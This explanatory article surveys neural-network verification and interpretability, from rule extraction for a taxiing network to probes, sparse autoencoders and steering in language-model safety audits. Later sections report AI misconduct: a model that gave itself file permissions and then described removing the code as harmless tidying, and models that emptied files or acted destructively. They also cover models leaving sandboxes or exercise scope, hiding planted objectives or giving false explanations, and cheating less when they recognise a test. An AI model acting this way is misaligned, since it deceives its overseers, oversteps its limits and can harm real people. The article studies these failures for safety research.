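To find rules in a larger network, Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the activations in one layer, usually near the output. It labels each input by whether the output has the chosen property, then trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the activations. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a rule, and the number of inputs that follow the path is the rule's support.

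Prophecy then tries to prove the rule with Marabou, the solver that VeriX also uses. It bounds the supporting inputs and their activations with a box, and uses Marabou to search it for a counterexample. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the box, if necessary to a single training image, for which the rule is certain to hold. A "proved" rule may therefore cover a large region or just one image.

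Gopinath and colleagues give two examples from a network that reads handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, and on test images the rule covered 78% of the fives and made no mistakes. But it uses a layer of ten neurons, which appear to be the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to be below 1,779, so it largely restates the network's decision. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer and could have revealed more, but it covered only 18% of the twos. Within 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

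They also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and looked for rules that predict when it classifies cars and trucks correctly. A rule for correct answers was always right on the training images but only 67% of the time on the test images. The published figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so picking images at random would have worked just as well. With 263,168 activations per image and fewer than 500 images, a decision tree can easily find meaningless patterns.

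In the NASA talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat calls Prophecy's rules "contracts" and matches them to EASA's objective of verifying a trained model against its requirements. The match holds only for the output side of a rule, because engineers write requirements before they build a network, whereas Prophecy derives the condition on the neurons from the finished network.

### What the rules revealed about TaxiNet

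TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centreline) and heading error (its angle to the centreline). According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

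Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, used Prophecy to find rules that predict whether TaxiNet's estimates are correct, meaning within 1 metre or 5 degrees of the truth. From 13,885 images they obtained 396 rules for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones. Under one rule, which had a support of 1,792 images, the cross-track estimate is correct if five particular neurons are off.

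Such a rule doesn't explain what its neurons respond to, so Kadron and colleagues computed Grad-CAM++ heatmaps for them. These highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as experts expected. A heatmap for the cross-track output itself highlighted most of the image, so the rule helped narrow down the relevant area.

For a rule about incorrect estimates, one heatmap highlighted a blue line on the ground, and Kadron and colleagues concluded that the line probably interferes with the estimate. They didn't erase the line to see whether the error disappeared. In another scene that matched the same rule, the heatmap highlighted nothing.

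Marabou couldn't handle TaxiNet, so Kadron and colleagues used TinyNet, a much smaller network that receives the image as 128 brightness values. They grouped consecutive images that matched the same rule into sequences and tried to prove that the cross-track estimate stays within 10 metres. They succeeded for 33 of 111 sequences, the longest of which had 17 images.

These proofs don't show that the estimates are correct. A network that always reported "0 metres from the centreline" would satisfy the same property on every image. Kadron and colleagues couldn't use Marabou to check correctness because they had no formula for the aircraft's true position in an arbitrary image, so the rules left the specification problem unsolved.

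### The rules as runtime checks

An unproven rule can still be useful if it warns of errors during operation. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) rejected TaxiNet's estimate whenever the activations matched a rule for incorrect behaviour. They sorted the estimates into five ranges of distance and three of angle, and counted an estimate as correct if it was in the right range.

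Of 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the check. For distance, accuracy was 65.8% on the images that passed and 62.4% on all images. For angle, it was 76% on the images that passed and 70% on all images. According to the published counts for angle, the check rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong estimates, or about a third, and missed the rest. It also rejected 840 correct estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then calculated how the check would affect the whole taxiing system. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. They found that the check made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway, and that aborts would be very rare. But they assumed that each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether the previous one passed. With ten attempts, the chance of an abort would then be 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100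 million. Real aborts would probably be much more common, because consecutive images from a slowly moving aircraft look much the same. Kadron and colleagues had found up to 65 in a row that matched a single rule for incorrect estimates.

### Borrowing words from a vision-language model

Prophecy's conditions refer to neurons, so someone still has to work out what those neurons mean. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to supply human-readable terms. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and an image's embedding is similar to that of a suitable caption.

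Mangal and colleagues worked with ResNet18, a classifier for ten classes such as trucks, cars and cats. Its encoder also turns an image into 512 numbers, from which a single linear layer, the head, computes the class scores. To measure a concept such as "wheels" in this classifier, they first average CLIP's text embeddings for several captions that mention wheels. This gives a vector t for the concept. They then fit a linear map, with a matrix M and an offset d, that converts the classifier's embedding z of each training image into something close to CLIP's embedding of the same image. The strength of the concept is the cosine similarity between the converted embedding and the concept's vector:

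$$s_{\text{wheels}}(z) = \cos(Mz + d,\; t_{\text{wheels}})$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a simplified example with two-dimensional vectors, the converted embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for wheels is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for ears is (1, 0). The similarity is 0.96 for wheels and 0.6 for ears, so wheels are the stronger concept in this image.

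Engineers can now state a property in words and give it to a solver:

$$\text{predict(truck)} \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{wheels}} > s_{\text{ears}}$$

The solver searches for an embedding that the head classifies as a truck but in which the ears feature is at least as strong as the wheels feature. This takes only seconds because the head and the map are linear and the search does not involve the complicated encoder.

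The solver also needs a region to search. Mangal and colleagues drew a box around the embeddings of all the images the network classified as trucks, but properties often failed somewhere in it. A box in 512 dimensions contains many combinations of numbers that no real photograph produces, so a violation may not indicate a real fault. They then used Prophecy's rules to divide the truck and car embeddings into 21 smaller boxes. The violations were smaller in these boxes, but only three boxes had none, and each of those contained a single point. Mangal and colleagues compare their results to proofs of local robustness, since the properties held only in small regions.

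### If the concept map is wrong

The solver proves that one weighted sum of activations is greater than another. It doesn't check that these sums measure wheels and ears, an interpretation that comes from CLIP and the fitted map. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is sound only relative to this interpretation.

Suppose the vector for "wheels" responds to roads, because most photographs of wheels also show a road. The solver could then prove that whenever the network predicts a truck, the "wheels" feature is stronger than the "ears" feature. An engineer would conclude that the network recognises trucks by their wheels, although it might be relying on the road.

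Mangal and colleagues tested the concepts by counting how many images of each class satisfied the expected comparisons. Many truck images satisfied most of the comparisons, except those involving text. This test wouldn't expose the confusion of wheels with roads, because truck photographs would satisfy the comparison either way. Erasing the wheels from some photographs and the road from others would be a better test, because it would show which change lowers the score for wheels.

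The map introduces its own errors. It explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of the test images. In one example, CLIP recognised an aeroplane in the original image but classified the converted embedding as a ship. Like a probe, even a perfect map would show only that information about wheels is present, not that the head uses it.

### Locating faults in the encoder or the head

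Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use the same classifier and concept map for debugging. When the classifier gets an image wrong and CLIP gets it right, they give CLIP the classifier's converted embedding. If CLIP now misclassifies the image, they attribute the error to the classifier's encoder, because the embedding seems to have lost the necessary information. If CLIP is still correct, they attribute it to the head.

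The classifier misclassified 163 test images. CLIP classified 145 of those 163 correctly, and the method attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. Hu and colleagues checked the method on faults they introduced by randomising weights in known places.

| Where they randomised weights | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
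| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method was right for more than 90% of the errors in each of the first two cases. When the fault was in just one block of the encoder, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head. An engineer who relied on this result would retrain the head and leave the fault in place.

Hu and colleagues also compared all 18 concepts in pairs to find which ones the classifier handled badly. They suspected wheels and text in trucks, because several comparisons with these concepts held less often when the encoder was at fault. The differences ranged from 25 to 45 percentage points, but the encoder was at fault for only eight truck images, so 25 points is about two images.

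For their runtime check, Hu and colleagues recorded which comparisons usually hold for correct answers and which for wrong ones. The monitor flags an image if its pattern is closer to that of the wrong answers. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the overall results show that the monitor caught only 16.3% of misclassified images and passed 95.1% of correctly classified ones. The rates for individual classes are all 50% or higher, which is inconsistent with the overall 16.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the overall figures are right, the monitor caught about seven errors in the evaluation and raised about 60 false alarms.

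The monitor did better on images altered to mislead the network, catching 68% to 74% for three types of attack but only 10% for a fourth, which rarely fooled the classifier.

Hu and colleagues report that their version of CLIP reached only 14.8% accuracy when they changed the brightness of images. In a car, low sun could make the concept scores themselves unreliable just when the driving network needs checking.

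### Proofs that test an explanation

A wrong concept map can make a valid proof misleading. Gross and colleagues (2024) avoid this danger in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of its mechanism, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but becomes weak or useless.

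"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its method on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. For four numbers, each between 0 and 63, running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) gives its exact accuracy. This is a proof, but it is long and requires no understanding of the network.

The mechanism allows a shorter proof. The network's attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A program can check separately how much more attention larger numbers receive and how reliably the network copies them. These checks involve two or three numbers at a time, and there are only 262,144 combinations of three. The program has to use worst-case values for everything it doesn't check, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

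Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 of these networks. They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism makes proofs shorter, and that more faithful explanations give guarantees closer to the true accuracy. An explanation can therefore be assessed by the length of the proof and the tightness of the guarantee. This is a stricter test than judging whether a heatmap looks plausible, though a guarantee may also be weak because the proof is too conservative.

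The main obstacle to verifying larger networks this way is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation captures the regular part of the weights and leaves many small, irregular remainders. Suppose 100 remainders each shift the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output the same way, for a total of 1. As these allowances build up from step to step, the guarantee can become worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would mean giving up the guarantee.

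Their networks had one layer and lacked several standard components of larger transformers, and the proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about how the networks work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism and cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 study used small networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. The correct answer is exactly defined in both tasks, so compact proofs don't supply the missing formula for "runway".

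### Models built to be readable

Engineers can build a model that people can read directly instead of trying to explain an opaque network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models. She reasoned that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, particularly for tables of data with meaningful columns.

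Individual pixels, unlike the columns of a table, have no human-readable meaning, so Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for images in 2020. One network estimates a list of named concepts, and a second, usually simple model makes the decision from those estimates alone. A runway detector could estimate "markings", "edge lights" and "paved surface". Engineers could then read the formula that combines these estimates and easily prove that the second model never reports a runway when the estimate for markings is zero.

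The concept scores can carry information that their names don't suggest. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then trained a second model to predict from these two scores alone whether other digits were odd or even. None of these digits was a 4 or a 5, so the scores should have been useless, but the predictions were better than chance. The second model can learn to use the difference between scores such as 0.02 and 0.07, even though both mean "no".

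A runway detector's score for markings might be 0.97 when approach lights are present and 0.91 when they aren't. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this difference, though it may make the detector less accurate. Rounding wouldn't help if the first network had learned to give markings a high score whenever approach lights are present. The proof about the final formula would still be correct, but the detector would miss runways without lights.

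## Looking inside language models before release

Engineers have no table of correct answers for a large language model and no short list of concepts to check one by one, so its developer decides whether to release it mainly by testing it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI describe these tests in a system card, a long document published with each major model. But a model's answers might not reveal that it has a hidden goal, or that it behaves well only because it recognises a test, so Anthropic in particular also examines its models' internal activations.

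### Features, probes and steering

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so developers look for meaningful directions across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, it converts the activations of one layer into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

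$$\Big\|a - \sum_{j} f_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j$$

Here a is the list of activations, dⱼ is a learned direction of length 1, and fⱼ ≥ 0 is the strength of that direction in a. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. A feature is a direction together with its strength on a given input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. The strengths total 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favours the single feature.

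The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so a language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a short label for it. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Each label is a guess based on the passages the labeller saw. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that responds to these people could mean "doctor" or "male", and it would be impossible to tell which from the data.

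A developer who knows in advance which property to look for can instead train a probe for it, for example on activations from tests and from ordinary conversations. As with the probes on driving models, a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Steering tests this by adding a direction v to a layer's activations h while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

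The direction v can be a sparse autoencoder's feature or the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If the averages are (2, 1) for honest answers and (1, 3) for dishonest ones, v is (1, −2). The developer adds αv to the activations, which is (0.5, −1) when α is 0.5. A negative α pushes the model the other way. Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so the developer should also try random directions of the same length to check whether a change in behaviour is specific to v.

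### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The exercise doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. It also included only one team without this access for comparison.

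Sheshadri and colleagues made such exercises repeatable by replacing the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They trained the behaviour into half the models with example conversations and into the other half with invented documents describing it. They then trained every model, either mildly or more strongly, not to confess.

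The investigator could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model and tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's part | 53.2% |
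| Many prompts with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only question the model, but they do so in unusual ways and on a large scale, using prompts written by a second language model. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with conversation alone. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

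Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the questioning tools did better, with 15 successes each. In another case, the model's hidden behaviour was writing code that works only on the given test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable investigator might have made better use of these features.

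The benchmark can't measure how often the same procedure would wrongly flag a sound model, because every model tested had a planted behaviour and the investigator always named ten candidates.

### When the model's own explanation is unreliable

Questioning a model works well if it describes its own behaviour accurately, but a deceptive model may not. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the accuracy of these descriptions in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, including its price and colour. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of the facts. One third of the models learned to explain their rule honestly, one third learned to describe a false rule, and one third had no training in explanation.

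An investigator saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted further decisions. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I}$$

I is the information, in natural units (nats), that the tool provides about the model's next decision beyond the ten examples and the model's own explanation. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully, the tool adds no information.

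| Information given to the investigator | No trained explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

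Asking the model worked best when the model was honest, but was slightly harmful when it wasn't. Relevance patching, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, was the best internal tool in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool gave higher scores to facts that the rule used. The gradient-based tools scored a relevant fact above an irrelevant one at least 79% of the time, while sparse autoencoders did so about half the time, which is what chance would give. The autoencoder's features mostly reflected the content of the input rather than what the model did with it. But even the best tool had only a modest advantage. A simple program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples scored 78.5% in the condition with false explanations,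 almost the same as relevance patching, though the program had the advantage of being given the form of the rule.

Both benchmarks put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because the autoencoders were trained on the original models, before the researchers planted the behaviours. They may have no dedicated feature for a rule the model learned later.

That excuse doesn't apply to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied faults that the models already had. In one case, the language model Gemma said that a function called randomNum(max, min), given the inputs 10 and 2, would produce numbers from 2 to 9, when the code produces 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When an automated investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made it in only one of 30, so the names had misled the model.

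Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another language model to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could read the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult, up to five times, a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and also after an agent spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. In the cases where the edited feature did cause the behaviour, one of the language-based tools identified it as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

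This negative result is credible partly because Karvonen had helped to develop one of the tools and most of his co-authors worked at Anthropic, which uses similar tools in its assessments. The test excluded steering, which can imitate the effect of an edit. It also does not settle whether the tools can detect a particular state, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. To explain an ordinary fault, however, a developer can run the edited prompts directly, and a complete investigation done this way costs one or two dollars.

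### Simple probes and unfamiliar data

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets to compare probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with a simpler method, probes trained on the raw activations. They included difficult conditions in which the features might have helped, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The features gave no consistent advantage.

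In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data, while probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on those requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it described a wider shift from trying to understand networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, lists this "pragmatic" approach as one of six directions in the field.

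Features can also stop working on unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations, but that didn't carry over to text from the web. Steering with features works on some inputs and fails or has side effects on others, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have also produced plausible features from networks with random weights.

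The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when testers are searching for unexpected faults, as with the model that opposed AI regulation, because nobody could have trained a probe for them. For monitoring a known risk, the evidence favours trying a simple probe first.

### What internal evidence adds to a system card

Anthropic devoted a section of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview to "white-box" analyses, which use the model's internals. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. It looked for features related to deception, test awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

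These tools helped Anthropic interpret misconduct that researchers had already seen. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of Claude Mythos inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described this as harmless tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. A natural-language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step. Without the internal evidence, a reader might have accepted the model's account.

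The translation deserves some caution because a natural-language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately rather than to make true statements. One model describes the activations, and another reconstructs them from the description. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool reads. In the case of the edited file, two different tools gave consistent readings and the model's actions fitted them, which makes the interpretation more convincing than a reading from either tool alone.

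In another case, a user asked for a change that required deleting files but forgot to provide a tool for deleting them, and the model emptied the files instead. The feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model went ahead anyway, so an active feature for wrongdoing is not evidence that a model will hold back. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and was probably not pursuing a hidden goal. These incidents seem to have occurred only in earlier versions, and the final version behaved better.

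In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. This finding can help a developer choose a remedy, because a model that already represents an action as forbidden may not need to learn the rule again.

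But observed failures changed the risk rating. In September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. These probably included tests of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

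### Models that recognise a test

A more distinctive use of interpretability tools is checking whether a model recognises when it is being tested. If it does, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Similarly, a network that accurately classifies horse photographs may be relying on copyright tags that other photographs lack.

A model may write that it suspects it is being tested, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, in an outside assessment, found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Counting written remarks can miss some of this awareness. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude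 Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that were especially easy to cheat on. The model almost never mentioned this awareness, which affected how it presented its work but not the code.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that natural-language autoencoders found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This difference suggests that the autoencoders are detecting something real, because a tool that found test awareness everywhere would give similar rates for both. But coding problems and conversations differ in other ways too, so real coding work of similar difficulty would be a better control.

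Developers also need to know whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour, and steering can help them find out. In 2025 Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of test awareness. Bad behaviour became more common in some tests, so the ordinary test results had been somewhat too favourable. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same kind of experiment on Mythos Preview.

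The reported figure rose to 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 with the more restricted Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. cheema (2026) explains the calculation in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with internal tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Transcripts counted towards the figure if they scored 6 or more, which meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The table also shows results from a separate behavioural test, taken from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That test counts how often a model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software.

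| Model | Test awareness linked to a choice | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Awareness of being tested probably doesn't account for the whole improvement in staying inside the sandbox, because Opus 5.5 was about as aware as Mythos 5.1 and went outside far less often. Awareness may still explain part of the difference between the two Mythos models, since the newer one recognised the test more often. The comparison is rough because awareness and sandbox behaviour were measured in different tests.

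cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or even in which direction. A share of 43% could reflect models that became more careful, models that became less careful because they thought nothing was at stake, or some of each.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that used no tools for looking inside the models. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and few real tests are labelled so openly. Still, the result shows that recognising a test can make Fable 5.2 look much safer than it is. Steering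 could complement such experiments by reducing a model's unprompted suspicion that it is being tested, which editing the prompt can't reliably do.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the increased suspicion makes the behaviour of the 5.2 models in real-world settings harder to predict. The internal evidence therefore lowered Anthropic's confidence in the test results, but the company kept its risk rating at low.

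### Release without an outside standard

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, Anthropic judges whether its own evidence is sufficient, under a policy it wrote. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design gave Anthropic outside evidence by testing the 5.2 model before release, but no outside authority sets acceptance criteria for what developers find inside a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the low rating for misalignment but complains that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes".

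Aviation has no ready-made standard for this evidence either, but an aviation authority can reject an explanation it finds unconvincing and ask for more tests or limits on use. For language models, no such authority decides how much a model's awareness of being tested invalidates a safety test, or whether a feature's label must be confirmed by steering.

Barez and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They point out that behavioural safety measures are also unreliable against a model that deceives its testers, so the weakness of internal tools doesn't justify relying on behavioural tests alone. Stronger guarantees, such as compact proofs, exist only for very small models.

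Lee and colleagues suggest that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An authority could apply these criteria by requiring a developer who reports that a model doesn't recognise a test to repeat the reading with a separately trained probe or autoencoder, and to predict how behaviour will change when steering suppresses the representation. It could also require the developer to publish the procedure's detection and false-alarm rates, measured with planted faults. AuditBench provides detection rates but not false-alarm rates. On its hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, even with ten guesses per attempt, so a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults.
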